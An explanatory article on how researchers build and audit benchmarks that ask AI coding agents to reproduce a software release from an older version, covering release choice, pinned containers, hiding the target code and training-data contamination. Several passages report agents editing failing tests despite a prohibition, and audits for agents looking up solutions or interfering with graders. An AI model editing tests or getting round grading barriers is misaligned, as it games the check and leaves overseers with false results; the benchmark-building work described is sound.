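# Building coding-agent tasks from software version upgrades: snapshots, specifications and tests

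## What a version-upgrade task is

In a version-upgrade task, an AI coding agent starts with an older release of a real program and has to reproduce what a newer release does. One task in *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the code of version 3.6.0 of Optuna, a Python library that searches for good settings for machine-learning models, and a five-part description of new behaviour. The agent must edit the code to add this behaviour, which Optuna's maintainers shipped in version 4.0.0. Hidden tests, adapted from Optuna's own, then run on the edited code, and the agent solves the task only if all five parts pass.

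The five parts vary widely in scope. One requires a single method that reports whether a grid search has tried every combination of settings. Another requires the agent to move a storage system's code into a new public package and rename its classes, while the old names keep working and trigger a warning. The two real releases are 164 days apart, and after filtering, the change between them is 7,794 lines in 164 files. RoadmapBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically graded tasks), has 115 tasks of this kind.

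### Words for code and its history

Optuna's code is in a repository, a folder whose full history is recorded by a program called Git. Each saved step in that history is a commit, and maintainers can give a commit a lasting name, called a tag. When they publish a version for users (a release), they normally tag the commit it came from so that anyone can recover that exact code years later. Many also publish release notes, which describe what changed.

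A diff lists the lines that differ between two commits. It is divided into hunks, each a run of neighbouring changes, and the number of hunks roughly indicates how scattered a release's changes are. *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) reports that the diff between versions 8.2.2 and 8.3.0 of pytest, a Python testing tool, has 986 hunks in 102 files. A patch is a diff saved in a form that a program can apply to the code.

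Contributors to a shared repository usually propose changes by opening a pull request, a set of commits that others can review before a maintainer merges it. Many pull requests address an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature.

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a small part of a program and checks the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test included with the fix calls `kernS` on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. A different version of Python or of a library can make a correct program fail its tests, so benchmark builders run everything in a container, a package that holds the program together with the system files, language version and libraries it needs.

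### The recipe inherited from SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds its tasks from merged pull requests on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. A merged pull request that closes an issue often contains everything a task needs. The issue can serve as the problem statement and the contributor's code as a reference solution, and any tests the contributor added can be used to check an agent's solution.

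SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. Only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files were considered. For each candidate, the updated tests were run once on the old code and once with the contributor's change added. A candidate was kept only if installation succeeded and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, roughly one for every forty pull requests collected.

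The model being tested gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the complete code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the real fix and pass after it, check whether the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after, check whether the attempt broke something that used to work; the median task has 51 of these. An attempt must pass every test of both kinds. Grading doesn't compare the attempt with the contributor's code, so a quite different solution can get full credit.

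One weakness of this recipe is that contributors write tests for their own solution, sometimes after a discussion the agent never sees. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the tasks for this and similar faults, and the 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the original benchmark. By spring 2026, the leading models scored above 80% on Verified, according to Xu and colleagues, and it had become hard to learn much about strong agents from single issues.

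In the 2023 experiments, a retrieval program picked some files and the model wrote a patch from them. Benchmarks now test coding agents, which work in a loop of reading files, running commands, looking at the output and editing again. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the program that carries out these actions and returns the results to the model. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a model paired with its scaffold a "system" and reports results only for the pair, which seems right for every benchmark discussed below.

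### From one issue to a whole release

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a larger unit of work, reusing repositories and test environments from SWE-bench and a related collection. The agent starts at one tagged version and is asked to make the changes described in the release note for the next.

One of their tasks is to upgrade dvc, a tool for managing versions of data files, from version 0.33.1 to 0.34.0. The release note has eight items. They cover, among other things, more readable printing of metrics files, a command that should stop silently overwriting an existing setting, a workaround for macOS and a faulty progress bar. Another is about where the project stores its own images, which has little to do with how dvc behaves for its users. The note also includes medal emojis for contributors and a welcome to a new one.

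Developers write release notes to describe finished work, not to tell a programmer what to build, and readers will get the code whether or not they understand the description. An issue is not a formal specification either, but its author wants a change that has not happened yet and so has a reason to describe it. The notes for version 2023.7.0 of dask, a parallel computing library and another of the SWE-EVO projects, include the line "Simplify astype implementation". The linked pull request adds only two checklist items, one about tests and one about routine code checks. An agent can learn almost nothing from this. That may not matter here, because a simplification should not change behaviour, but the agent cannot be sure.

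A release also bundles several changes, and the agent has to get all of them right. An agent that makes each of eight unrelated changes correctly 90% of the time would complete all eight only 43% of the time. Real changes are often related, so one bad edit can break several others. Le and colleagues chose not to split a release into a sequence of separately specified pull requests because they thought this would be close to repeated single-issue repair. However, their default setting appends the text of every pull request and issue linked in the release note, so the agent can still see much of the breakdown.

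The tasks also differ greatly in size. Xu and colleagues compare benchmarks by the length of the real solution: about 33 changed lines for SWE-bench Verified, about 611 for SWE-EVO and about 3,700 for RoadmapBench. The ordering is surely right, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 33 matches the mean that Jimenez and colleagues give for all 2,294 original SWE-bench tasks, not for the 500 in Verified. The 611 is also a mean, while the 3,700 is a median. A few very large patches can raise a mean substantially but barely change a median. RoadmapBench's patches run from under 300 lines to over 30,000, so its mean is probably well above 3,700, and the comparison likely understates the gap.

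Releases have no typical size. The totals in *SWE-CHAIN* work out to about 690 lines of Python diff per upgrade, close to SWE-EVO and far from RoadmapBench, which excludes pairs of versions that differ by fewer than 500 lines. Large patches can also come from commit-sized tasks, such as those in FeatureBench, which the same comparison by Xu and colleagues lists at about 790 lines, more than SWE-EVO.

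Other measurements in Le and colleagues help show where the extra work lies. An average SWE-EVO solution edits 21 files and 51 functions, against 1.7 files and 3 functions in SWE-bench. The average specification has about 2,390 words, twelve times the length of an average SWE-bench issue, and the average task has 874 tests, against 121 in SWE-bench. But the programs are smaller, averaging 78,000 lines against 438,000. The added difficulty therefore probably comes from the number of places that have to change and still fit together, rather than from searching a larger codebase.

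### Two meanings of "oracle"

Papers on these benchmarks use the word "oracle" in three ways. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as an expected value inside a test, a specification, or sometimes an older version of the same program. The hidden tests are the oracle in this sense. Xu and colleagues use "oracle patch" for the real code change between the two releases, which other papers call the gold patch. Jimenez and colleagues use "oracle retrieval" for an experiment in which the model receives exactly the files that the real fix edited.

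It is safer to call the tests that grade an attempt "oracle tests" and the known solution the "reference patch". An attempt must pass the oracle tests but need not resemble the reference patch. Builders check the two against each other by running the tests on the reference patch. If every test passes, the task has at least one solution. This does not show that someone with only the specification could pass the same tests, because the maintainers already knew what they wanted when they wrote the patch.

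### Writing the new version, or coping with it

In a version-upgrade task, the agent writes the new version of a library, as its maintainers would. To many programmers, "version upgrade" suggests a different job: fixing their own code when a new version of somebody else's library breaks it. *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Java programs, with agents that consult the library's migration documentation, find the affected code and propose repairs. *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (2025) takes ten applications that use SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, and measures what share of their calls to the library an agent converts correctly. In both studies, the new library version already exists, and the agent adapts other code to it.

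Lin and colleagues collected 193 Python and 122 Java repositories whose tests pass in an environment from the time the code was written but fail in a modern one. The agent gets only the code and the failing environment, with no description of the problem, and succeeds when the old tests pass again. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) produces such failures automatically for 1,145 Python repositories. It puts a filter in front of the public Python package index that offers packages as they stood on a chosen date, then moves the date forward to see which test suites break.

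In these tasks the program's intended behaviour should stay the same, so the existing tests can serve as the specification and the agent may run them freely. However, some of the systems that Lin and colleagues studied edited the failing tests, although the prompt forbade it. A version-upgrade task, by contrast, asks for behaviour that the old tests don't cover, so the new tests have to stay hidden and the written specification has to provide nearly all the information.

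Real releases mix the two kinds of work. The dask release mentioned above, for example, includes a maintenance item that adjusts a test because pandas, a library dask builds on, deprecated a function.

### Three benchmarks and the steps of construction

Most of the evidence on version-upgrade tasks comes from three benchmarks. Every task in SWE-EVO and RoadmapBench starts from the maintainers' own code. SWE-CHAIN links upgrades into 12 chains, and only the first upgrade in each chain starts from the maintainers' release. Each later upgrade starts from the code the agent produced for the previous one, including any mistakes.

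| Benchmark | First posted | Tasks | Languages | Source of the specification | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO, by Le and colleagues | December 2025 | 48, from 7 projects | Python | Release notes, plus the unedited text of linked issues and pull requests | The project's own tests, as changed for the new release |
| RoadmapBench, by Xu and colleagues | May 2026 | 115, from 17 projects | Python, TypeScript, C++, Go, Rust | A roadmap that the builders wrote from release notes and diffs | The project's tests, adapted by the builders |
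| *SWE-CHAIN* | May 2026 | 155 upgrades, from 9 packages | Python | 1,660 requirements that a language model wrote from release notes and diffs | The new release's own test suite |

The papers divide the construction into stages in different ways, but the work comes in roughly this order:

1. Choose two neighbouring releases with a documented difference that tests can detect.
2. Freeze the older release, with its language version and libraries, and close off every route to the newer one.
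3. Turn the release notes into requirements, often with the diff as a check on what really changed.
4. State the required names and behaviour without giving away how the maintainers implemented them.
5. Run the newer release's tests on both versions to find out which ones detect the new behaviour and which ones guard the old.
6. Compare those tests with the specification and look for demands that appear only in the tests.
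7. Review the task, let agents attempt it, and repair whatever turns out to be the task's fault.
8. Decide how to score a complete solution, a partial one, and one that breaks something that used to work.

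## Choosing the two releases

A release pair consists of two consecutive versions that a project's maintainers tagged and published. The agent starts from the source release and must reproduce the behaviour of the target release. Le and colleagues define the pair in a way that a program can check. The starting commit must itself have a version tag, and the target must be the next tagged version.

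Builders can also cut a project's history in other places, and several have done so.

### Commits, milestones and removed features

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) find each unbroken stretch of commits on a project's main branch during which its dependencies (the other libraries it needs) stay the same. They use the first and last commits of each stretch as the start and the goal, so one container can run both versions. They began with 4,923 Python repositories that had more than 500 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) and at least three years of maintenance, and found 8,311 pairs that differ by 1,000 lines or more. They built a working environment for 1,458 of these pairs. In 137 of those, the goal's tests could run on the starting code, and at least five more of them passed at the goal than at the start. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 pairs with the longest histories, which average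 233 days and 71 commits. No maintainer described the change between two such commits, so one agent writes requirements from the failing tests and another does the programming.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called EvoClaw, regroups commits by purpose. A language-model agent picks out commits that begin a new line of work, gathers the related commits around each one into a "milestone", and works out which milestones depend on which. The pipeline then replays the commits in that order on top of an old release. This produced 98 milestones from seven repositories in five languages. Because the commits are reordered, the code between two milestones may never have existed in the project's real history, and the commits don't always fit together. Of the 4,090 tests named in the commits, the test program could load 3,563, or 87%. The "milestone releases" in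 *EvoArena* (2026) are also groups of nearby commits rather than shipped versions.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, work backwards from finished code. They point out that the work on one feature is often scattered over several pull requests that are hard to connect afterwards. Instead of looking for those pull requests, they cut the feature out:

1. Choose a test file that covers one feature, and five other test files at random.
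2. Run all of them while recording which functions call which.
3. Have a language model decide which functions imported by the first test file belong to the feature, and which only help the test to run.
4. Follow the recorded calls from the feature's functions. Keep every function that the other tests also use, and delete the rest.
5. Check that the reduced program passes the other tests and fails the feature's tests, and that restoring the deleted code makes everything pass.

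Step 3 is the least reliable. On 605 import statements that experts had labelled, the model found 89% of the functions and classes under test, and 81% of its selections were correct. Zhou and colleagues then kept only tasks with more than 100 lines to write, at least ten individual tests of the feature, and a test file first committed after May 2022. This left 200 tasks from 24 Python repositories.

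These tasks are tidy, but they start from code that no developer ever worked from. The surrounding program was already written to fit the finished feature, and Zhou and colleagues note that it gives the agent clues about how the missing part should behave. The agent also has to replace deleted functions but seldom has to change what existing functions do. The Optuna upgrade, by contrast, includes renaming working classes, which is ordinary work for a maintainer.

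### The case for releases and the case against

The main argument for using releases is that someone outside the benchmark chose the boundaries. *SWE-CHAIN* objects to commit pairs and reconstructed milestones because their boundaries are not points at which a maintainer shipped a version. A commit in the middle of development may leave a feature half built. By the time of a release, the maintainers have decided that the code is fit for users, and they have normally run the tests and written down what changed. Two releases therefore give the benchmark builder a start, an end, a description and a test suite that belong together. Le and colleagues add that users receive software as releases, which mix fixes, features and maintenance.

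Deng and colleagues consider releases too coarse, because a release combines hundreds of commits into one update and hides which changes had to come first. They consider single commits too fine, because many only fix a typo. Their objection to releases is more about structure than size, since by their own figures an average milestone has 570 changed lines and an average SWE-EVO task has 611.

A more serious problem is that unrelated changes share a version number. In RoadmapBench's Optuna task, a check for an exhausted grid search has no evident connection to the renamed storage classes, although Xu and colleagues write that the parts of a task form a unified development objective. The parts are in the same task because they were ready at about the same time.

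The number of changes also varies greatly between releases. The SWE-EVO tasks that no tested system solved link to an average of 14.84 pull requests each. The easiest group, roughly three of the 48 tasks (about 6%), averages 1.67. A release that small is hardly more than a SWE-bench issue. For the largest releases, a single pass-or-fail result would be the same for an agent that missed one change out of fifteen as for one that got none right.

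A release seems the right unit for testing whether an agent can deliver what the maintainers delivered. But it is hard to tell which kind of work the agent failed at unless the builders also test the parts separately, as RoadmapBench does.

### How the three benchmarks select

Xu and colleagues start from programmer-maintained lists of open-source projects. A project needs at least 1,000 stars, five tagged releases and continued activity through 2025. At least three of its releases must have informative notes, not just lists of commits. Expert reviewers then choose pairs of consecutive versions. They must differ by at least 500 lines, and the notes must describe the change in enough detail to write a task from. At least one change must be visible from outside the program and suitable for a deterministic test (one that gives the same result every time). These steps produced the benchmark's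 115 pairs.

The published rules don't quite match the finished set. Some reference patches have fewer than 300 changed lines, probably because the 500-line rule applies to the whole difference between the releases and the builders trimmed the patches afterwards. The rules also list Java as one of the five languages, but the benchmark has C++ and no Java.

Le and colleagues applied their version-tag check to the existing tasks of SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, a similar collection made for training agents. They discarded tasks that caused installation or runtime errors or had no fail-to-pass test, which left a few hundred candidates. People then checked whether the release note, linked discussions, reference patch and tests agreed with one another, and reduced the set to 48.

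Reusing existing environments saves a lot of work because they already run, but it leaves the choice of releases partly to chance. A SWE-bench task starts at the commit on which a contributor based a pull request, so a release could enter SWE-EVO only if somebody had based a suitable pull request on the tagged commit. This is more likely in projects that tag versions frequently. SWE-EVO also requires only one fail-to-pass test per task, whereas Zhou and colleagues require at least ten, and 19% of SWE-EVO tasks have only one.

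*SWE-CHAIN* needed long runs of usable releases and relied on manual review to exclude unsuitable versions or whole chains. It also required every version in a chain to run in one container design without setup errors and to fail fewer than 0.25% of its own tests. The 12 remaining chains have 10 to 17 upgrades each.

Unlike RoadmapBench, they set no minimum upgrade size. The average size per chain ranges from about 225 changed lines of Python in PyJWT, a library for signed login tokens, to about 1,300 in one of the two chains from xarray, a library for labelled arrays. The average is below 500 lines in four of the 12 chains, so RoadmapBench's minimum would probably remove many of those upgrades. A benchmark that leaves out small releases, which are a normal part of maintenance, measures performance only on large ones.

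### When "next" is unclear

Many projects develop along several branches, so a release doesn't always descend from the one numbered just before it. Suppose that maintainers publish version 2.4.0 and then split the code. A maintenance branch receives only small fixes and becomes 2.4.1, while the main branch receives new features and becomes 2.5.0, which doesn't descend from 2.4.1. If the maintainers made the fix in 2.4.1 only on the maintenance branch, upgrading from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 removes it, and the release notes may not mention this. Release dates can also depart from version order, for example if the maintainers publish 2.4.2 a month after 2.5.0.

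Deng and colleagues ran into a related problem. Many projects create a branch to stabilise each release and put the tag there, so the commits between two tags include work done on the release branch and miss parallel work on the main one. To find where each release left the main branch, they use Git's merge-base command, which finds the last commit that two branches share. They then collect the main-branch commits between those two points.

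That suits milestones, but it would be wrong for a version-upgrade task, which needs the code that users received, including late fixes on the release branch. *SWE-CHAIN* compares the two versions' files directly with git diff, which works whether or not one version descends from the other. Merge-base is still useful as a warning. If the last commit that the two releases share is not the source release itself, the target doesn't descend from it, and someone should check whether the upgrade undoes anything.

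Withdrawn releases cause a different difficulty. Maintainers sometimes "yank" a version, or withdraw it from the package index after publication, usually because it is faulty. *SWE-CHAIN* skips yanked versions and those with negligible changes. It leaves out poetry 1.6.1 and pytest 8.1.0 and 8.3.1. This is sensible, since nobody should want an agent to reproduce a release that its maintainers withdrew. But skipping a version merges two upgrade steps into one. The step into pytest's 8.1 series has to start from an 8.0 release and include everything new in 8.1.0, while the notes for the following version normally describe only what changed since 8.1.0. The builder has to combine both sets of notes, or the specification will leave out most of the work.

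Some releases also rearrange a project without changing much of what it does. In RoadmapBench, the median upgrade touches 876 files in Fyne (a Go toolkit for graphical interfaces), 357 in Ruff (a code checker written in Rust) and two in thread-pool (a C++ library). Fyne's median of 20,339 changed lines is roughly 23 lines per file, while thread-pool's 1,065 is more than 500. Xu and colleagues attribute the high file counts in Go and Rust partly to generated code. The number of files is therefore a weak guide to how much thought an upgrade needs.

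Moving files is also awkward to grade. An agent that gets the behaviour right but leaves the files in place will pass unless the new tests import from the new locations. If they do, the agent will fail completely unless the specification gives those locations. RoadmapBench's rules set a minimum size for an upgrade but no maximum. Deng and colleagues flag any of their milestones that exceed the average size by more than one standard deviation, and try to split them.

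### What the samples represent

| Benchmark | Tasks or upgrades per project | Largest project's share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO, by Le and colleagues | dvc 26, dask 8, requests 4, pydantic 3, modin 3, conan 2, scikit-learn 2 | 54% |
| RoadmapBench, by Xu and colleagues | Python: Polars 13, PyG 10, Optuna 8, spaCy 5, Falcon 5. TypeScript: MikroORM 10, Prisma 9, Valibot 3. C++: Glaze 14, thread-pool 6. Go: Fiber 6, Kitex 6, Fyne 5. Rust: Ratatui 6, Diesel 3, Slint 3, Ruff 3 | 12% |
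| *SWE-CHAIN* | pytest 28, conan 27, xarray 21, Flask 17, PyJWT 15, attrs 13, Jinja2 12, urllib3 12, poetry 10 | 18% |

In SWE-EVO, 26 of the 48 tasks come from one program, dvc, so the overall score depends heavily on how well agents handle it. Successive dvc releases also share most of their code, so an agent that misunderstands dvc's design may fail many of those tasks for the same reason. This makes the set less informative than 48 independent tasks would be.

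Le and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that their scores don't favor any single repository, citing average results per project for 11 models. Those figures can't be right as they stand, so the question of bias toward dvc remains open. With one of the two scaffolds, the 11 models are listed as resolving 8.72% of the dvc tasks but having an average "fix rate" of 5.63%. The fix rate gives full marks for a resolved task and partial marks for some progress, so its average can't be lower than the resolved rate. With the other scaffold, weighting the listed resolved rates by the number of tasks in each project gives about 3% overall, while the same models' published totals average nearly 10%.

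RoadmapBench is much better spread, but its subjects overlap with its languages. All 36 of its tasks in machine learning and data come from the Python projects, and all 14 in user interfaces come from Go and Rust. A low score in machine learning might be due to the subject, the language or the practices of four projects. Its C++ results come from only two libraries. SWE-EVO and SWE-CHAIN are entirely in Python, so they don't test whether their findings hold in languages where a compiler rejects a faulty program before any test runs.

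All three benchmarks favor projects with good release notes and working tests. This probably makes the tasks easier than typical maintenance, since a team that documents its releases well is also likely to keep its code in order. Models are also most likely to have seen the later versions of popular projects in training. The size and testability rules may make the tasks harder by excluding trivial releases. RoadmapBench also accepts only tasks on which models of different strength get distinguishable scores. A resolved rate of 39% on tasks selected this way doesn't mean that the agent could produce 39% of open-source releases.

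Claims about the kinds of work these tasks represent also need care. Nearly all of the projects are libraries, frameworks and tools for other programmers, with a public interface that a test can call. A company's internal application often has neither such an interface nor published release notes. Le and colleagues list further reasons for changing software that their tasks don't cover, including security advisories, dependency updates and refactoring that follows a design document. Requiring a deterministic test of visible behaviour also gives little weight to changes meant only to make a program faster or easier to maintain.

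Claims about duration are the easiest to overstate. Xu and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of development work that spans weeks or months. The two Optuna releases are 164 days apart, but volunteers and employees may have worked on the project every day or only now and then during that time. An agent that completes the upgrade in two hours has reproduced the tested part of their work, but we can't tell from the release dates how many hours that work took.

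## Freezing the old release and hiding the new one

An agent needs a copy of the source release that still runs, so builders make a pinned snapshot, which fixes the exact versions of the code, its dependencies and the tools that run it. These tools include the Python interpreter or Rust compiler, the test runner and the operating-system packages. Builders save the snapshot as an image, a read-only template from which they can start identical containers.

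Checking out the old tag freezes only the project's own code. Projects often accept a range of versions for a dependency, such as "2.0 or later", so an installer run today may pick a version published after the old release. The 315 broken repositories in RepoRescue show that newer dependencies can break old code.

The target release's tests may need a library that the source release never used. If the image lacks that library, the tests fail however good the agent's code is. When an agent fails, Xu and colleagues check, among other things, whether the image lacks a dependency or environment variable that the task needs. The environment should therefore contain the old code plus whatever the new tests require, although a library that the old code doesn't use gives the agent a small clue about the new version.

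The container's language version matters too. The model that Xu and colleagues used to classify failures attributed one failed attempt at version 3.0.0 of Falcon, a Python web framework, to a function call that stopped working in Python 3.10. That Python version came out about six months after Falcon 3.0.0, so if the diagnosis is right, the container runs a newer Python than Falcon's maintainers had, and code that worked for them can fail in it. The reference patch does pass in the container, but the builders adjust each reference patch until it does.

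### One image for many releases

SWE-EVO has an image for each task, but it reuses environments that other researchers built for single issues. If some of the new release's tests need a library that the image lacks, those tests fail even with the reference patch, so they are left out of the list that an agent must pass. The task stays in the benchmark, but its tests cover less of the upgrade.

*SWE-CHAIN* uses one environment for a whole chain of upgrades. Each chain has a handwritten installation recipe that pins the Python interpreter and the dependencies shared by all the versions, and lets the remaining packages vary according to each release's requirements. One image can then run the tests of every version. The chain for attrs, a library that generates routine parts of Python classes, runs from version 21.3.0 to 26.1.0. These version numbers begin with the year, so a single interpreter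 has to work with more than four years of releases.

Before using a chain, the builders run each release's own tests on the maintainers' code. Fewer than 0.25% may fail, which allows nine failures in a suite of 4,000. The maintainers' code should pass its own tests, so more failures would suggest a fault in the environment. The check is less likely to detect tests that skip themselves because an optional library is missing.

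*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives an idea of how much work such environments take. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, cuts the commit histories of Python projects into chains of 20 requests. The requests are smaller than releases, but each chain also needs one image in which every stage runs. Cuadron and Gupta tested each image by applying the developers' 20 patches in order and running the hidden tests after each one. Of 397 environments, 225 passed without repair. An AI agent that could edit only the installation recipe repaired 167 more, and the remaining five could not be repaired.

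An audit then found that some of the repaired images passed because the repairs had changed how the tests behaved. The check had been running inside the same image it was checking. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 suspect environments and moved the check to a separate container. Anyone who lets an agent build environments probably needs to do the same with their checks.

They also certify the finished image, identified by a fingerprint of its contents, rather than the recipe for building it. The same recipe run a year later could install different packages. Even the same image can give different results, and they discarded four chains because a test's outcome changed between runs.

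### When the package is also the test tool

Two of the chains in *SWE-CHAIN* upgrade pytest, which also runs the tests in all the others. For any other package, a builder can pin pytest and let the agent change only the package, but in these two chains the agent edits the tool used to grade its work.

If the agent's copy of pytest runs the hidden tests, a bug in test discovery or reporting can prevent any results from being recorded, even for features that work. If a separate, pinned pytest runs them, the builder must check that the tests still exercise the agent's copy, because a Python process normally loads only one package of a given name.

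*SWE-CHAIN* describes general protections but no special arrangement for pytest. When a test file imports something that doesn't exist yet, a pytest plugin inserts a placeholder so that the file's other tests can still run. The grader writes each result to disk as it arrives, so a crash doesn't lose earlier results, and it overrides configuration options that would not work. But plugins depend on the copy of pytest they run in, which in these two chains may be the code the agent has just edited.

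In the default setting, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 66% of the upgrade tests in the chain that starts at pytest 8.0, and GPT-5.5 passed 53%. These published scores at least rule out that the maintainers' new pytest was running in place of the agent's, since nearly every test would then have passed.

Other results from the same chain suggest that broken machinery does affect the scores. When the builders supplied only raw release notes with linked discussions, or only short problem statements, both models broke roughly nine to twelve previously passing tests for every upgrade test they passed. With the default specification, they broke about one previously passing test for every seven to twelve upgrade tests they passed. *SWE-CHAIN* attributes the difference to the default specification's clearer statement of what must not change. That may well be part of the explanation, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed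 almost as many upgrade tests with the short problem statements (63%) as with the default (66%), so its understanding of the new features can't have been much worse. A single bad edit that stopped most of the suite from running would produce the same pattern. Results for each step of those runs would show which explanation is right.

### Closing the routes to the new code

The target release is public, and an agent that finds it can copy it. Builders have to close several routes:

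- **Later history.** A full copy of a repository made today also contains everything that happened after the source release. Xu and colleagues keep the earlier history and remove all later branches and tags. Cuadron and Gupta rebuild Git's storage from scratch with only the earlier commits, since removing a name doesn't immediately remove the data behind it.
- **Code hosts and package registries.** Le and colleagues block internet access and supply the text of linked issues and pull requests instead. RoadmapBench blocks access to the project's original repository. *SWE-CHAIN* tells agents not to fetch the released code, disables web search and package installation, and blocks some hosting and registry addresses, including the main Python package index.
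- **Installed copies.** The environments behind BOBA-Bench originally contained package records that named the future version. Cuadron and Gupta reset these records, delete stray copies of the later code, and check that Python loads the working copy. In *SWE-CHAIN*, the agent's container is built from the version at the start of the chain.
- **Tests and the reference patch.** RoadmapBench gives the agent neither. *SWE-CHAIN* runs the hidden tests in a separate container built from the target version. The agent receives nothing from it except, in some cases, an error report.

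Cutting off the network is the simplest of these measures to check, since a blocklist covers only the addresses its writers thought of. But a complete cut can be impractical because many commercial agents need a connection to reach their own model. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, left internet access on because Harbor, the framework that runs its tasks, required it for agents installed in cloud containers. *SWE Atlas* examined the agents' tool calls for attempts to look up solutions, and recommends disabling access in future. RoadmapBench also uses Harbor, and blocks the original repository rather than the whole network.

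Some protections make the task less realistic. *SWE-CHAIN* withholds the new test suite and also removes the old one from the agent's copy. A maintainer would run the existing tests after every change, but these agents have to preserve old behaviour without them. They might break fewer working features if they could run the old suite.

The same benchmark also deliberately reveals a little of the new version. If the hidden tests hit import failures or similar errors, the agent gets a report, which can include names the new version uses, and one chance to fix the errors. With this extra attempt, the average share of upgrade tests passed rose from 39.7% to 44.8%. Allowing it seems reasonable, because one wrong name could otherwise make tests fail despite a lot of correct work, but the higher figure no longer measures what an agent can do from the specification alone.

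Builders can also check afterwards whether the barriers worked. Cuadron and Gupta scanned 26,355 agent logs from an earlier round of runs for signs of interference with grading. They had a sample judged and confirmed no case in which an agent defeated the grader.

### What the models already remember

A sealed container doesn't remove what a model learned in training, which probably includes later releases of these popular projects. Researchers call this exposure to test material "contamination". A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no material.

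The best-known evidence is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). For each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and could adapt its questions over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had been revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

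Those examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a task from Django, a Python web framework. It reproduced details of the task description, the new pattern for checking usernames, and the line numbers of the change.
- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence about a Django login function that should not query the database without a username. It produced the exact condition that the developers had added, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.
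- Claude Opus 4.5 received an identifier and the subject of an issue in Astropy, a library for astronomers. It named the file and function, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it that the fix had removed.

The Astropy example is the weakest evidence because the fix only deleted code. The quoted text therefore comes from the old version, which an agent doing the task would already have. It shows that the model had learned Astropy's source code, but not necessarily that it had seen the fix. The two Django answers contain code that did not exist before the fixes, so they are much harder to explain unless the model had seen those fixes.

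OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't report how many tasks were affected, so the audit doesn't show how much of any score comes from memory.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django 4.1 did introduce it. The model had recalled what a later release contained and used this to pass tests that the description alone did not explain.

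For a version-upgrade task, this kind of memory probably matters more than verbatim recall of the patch. A model is unlikely to reproduce a 3,700-line change word for word, and it doesn't need to, because the new version's class names, default values and file layout also appear in its documentation, in tutorials and in programs that use it. A model that has learned to use Optuna 4.0 has already learned much of the interface that it must build in RoadmapBench.

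OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and larger collection. The same probing found fewer and milder cases there, and no complete patch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Do anonymous instructions and a long time span help?

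Xu and colleagues say they anonymise project names and version numbers in RoadmapBench's instructions, and their review rules forbid including either. Their published Optuna instructions call the program "this library" and give no version number, but the name Optuna still appears in four of the five parts. For example, the instructions require the agent to make functions importable from `optuna.artifacts` and to create a folder called `optuna/storages/journal/`.

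Better editing would not solve this, because the hidden tests import from those paths and the agent has to know them. The name also appears throughout the source code, and the agent can still read the repository's earlier history. To hide the package's identity, the builders would have to rename it throughout the code, the tests and the history, and a model might still recognise the algorithms. Removing the name from the introductory text probably makes little difference.

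There is some evidence that models do better on familiar projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, cites an experiment in which models saw only the text of an issue and had to name the faulty file. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other repositories. The review also cites work in which agents did worse without familiar cues from the repository. Thorough renaming might therefore lower scores on version-upgrade tasks. The other two benchmarks don't try to hide the project. The prompt in *SWE-CHAIN* names the package and both versions, and the problem statements that Le and colleagues print include links to the real project's issues.

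RoadmapBench's second defence against memorisation is that its releases date from 2017 to 2026, but for most of the tasks this spread seems more likely to increase the risk. A release from 2017 has had nine years to appear in copied repositories, tutorials and answers to users' questions. Only releases after a model's training cutoff are reliably new to it.

A model may have seen a release many times and still be unable to rebuild it. GPT-5.4 attempted the upgrade to Falcon 1.3.0, a release from 2017, and wrote one import in a form that prevented the whole package from loading, so all five parts failed.

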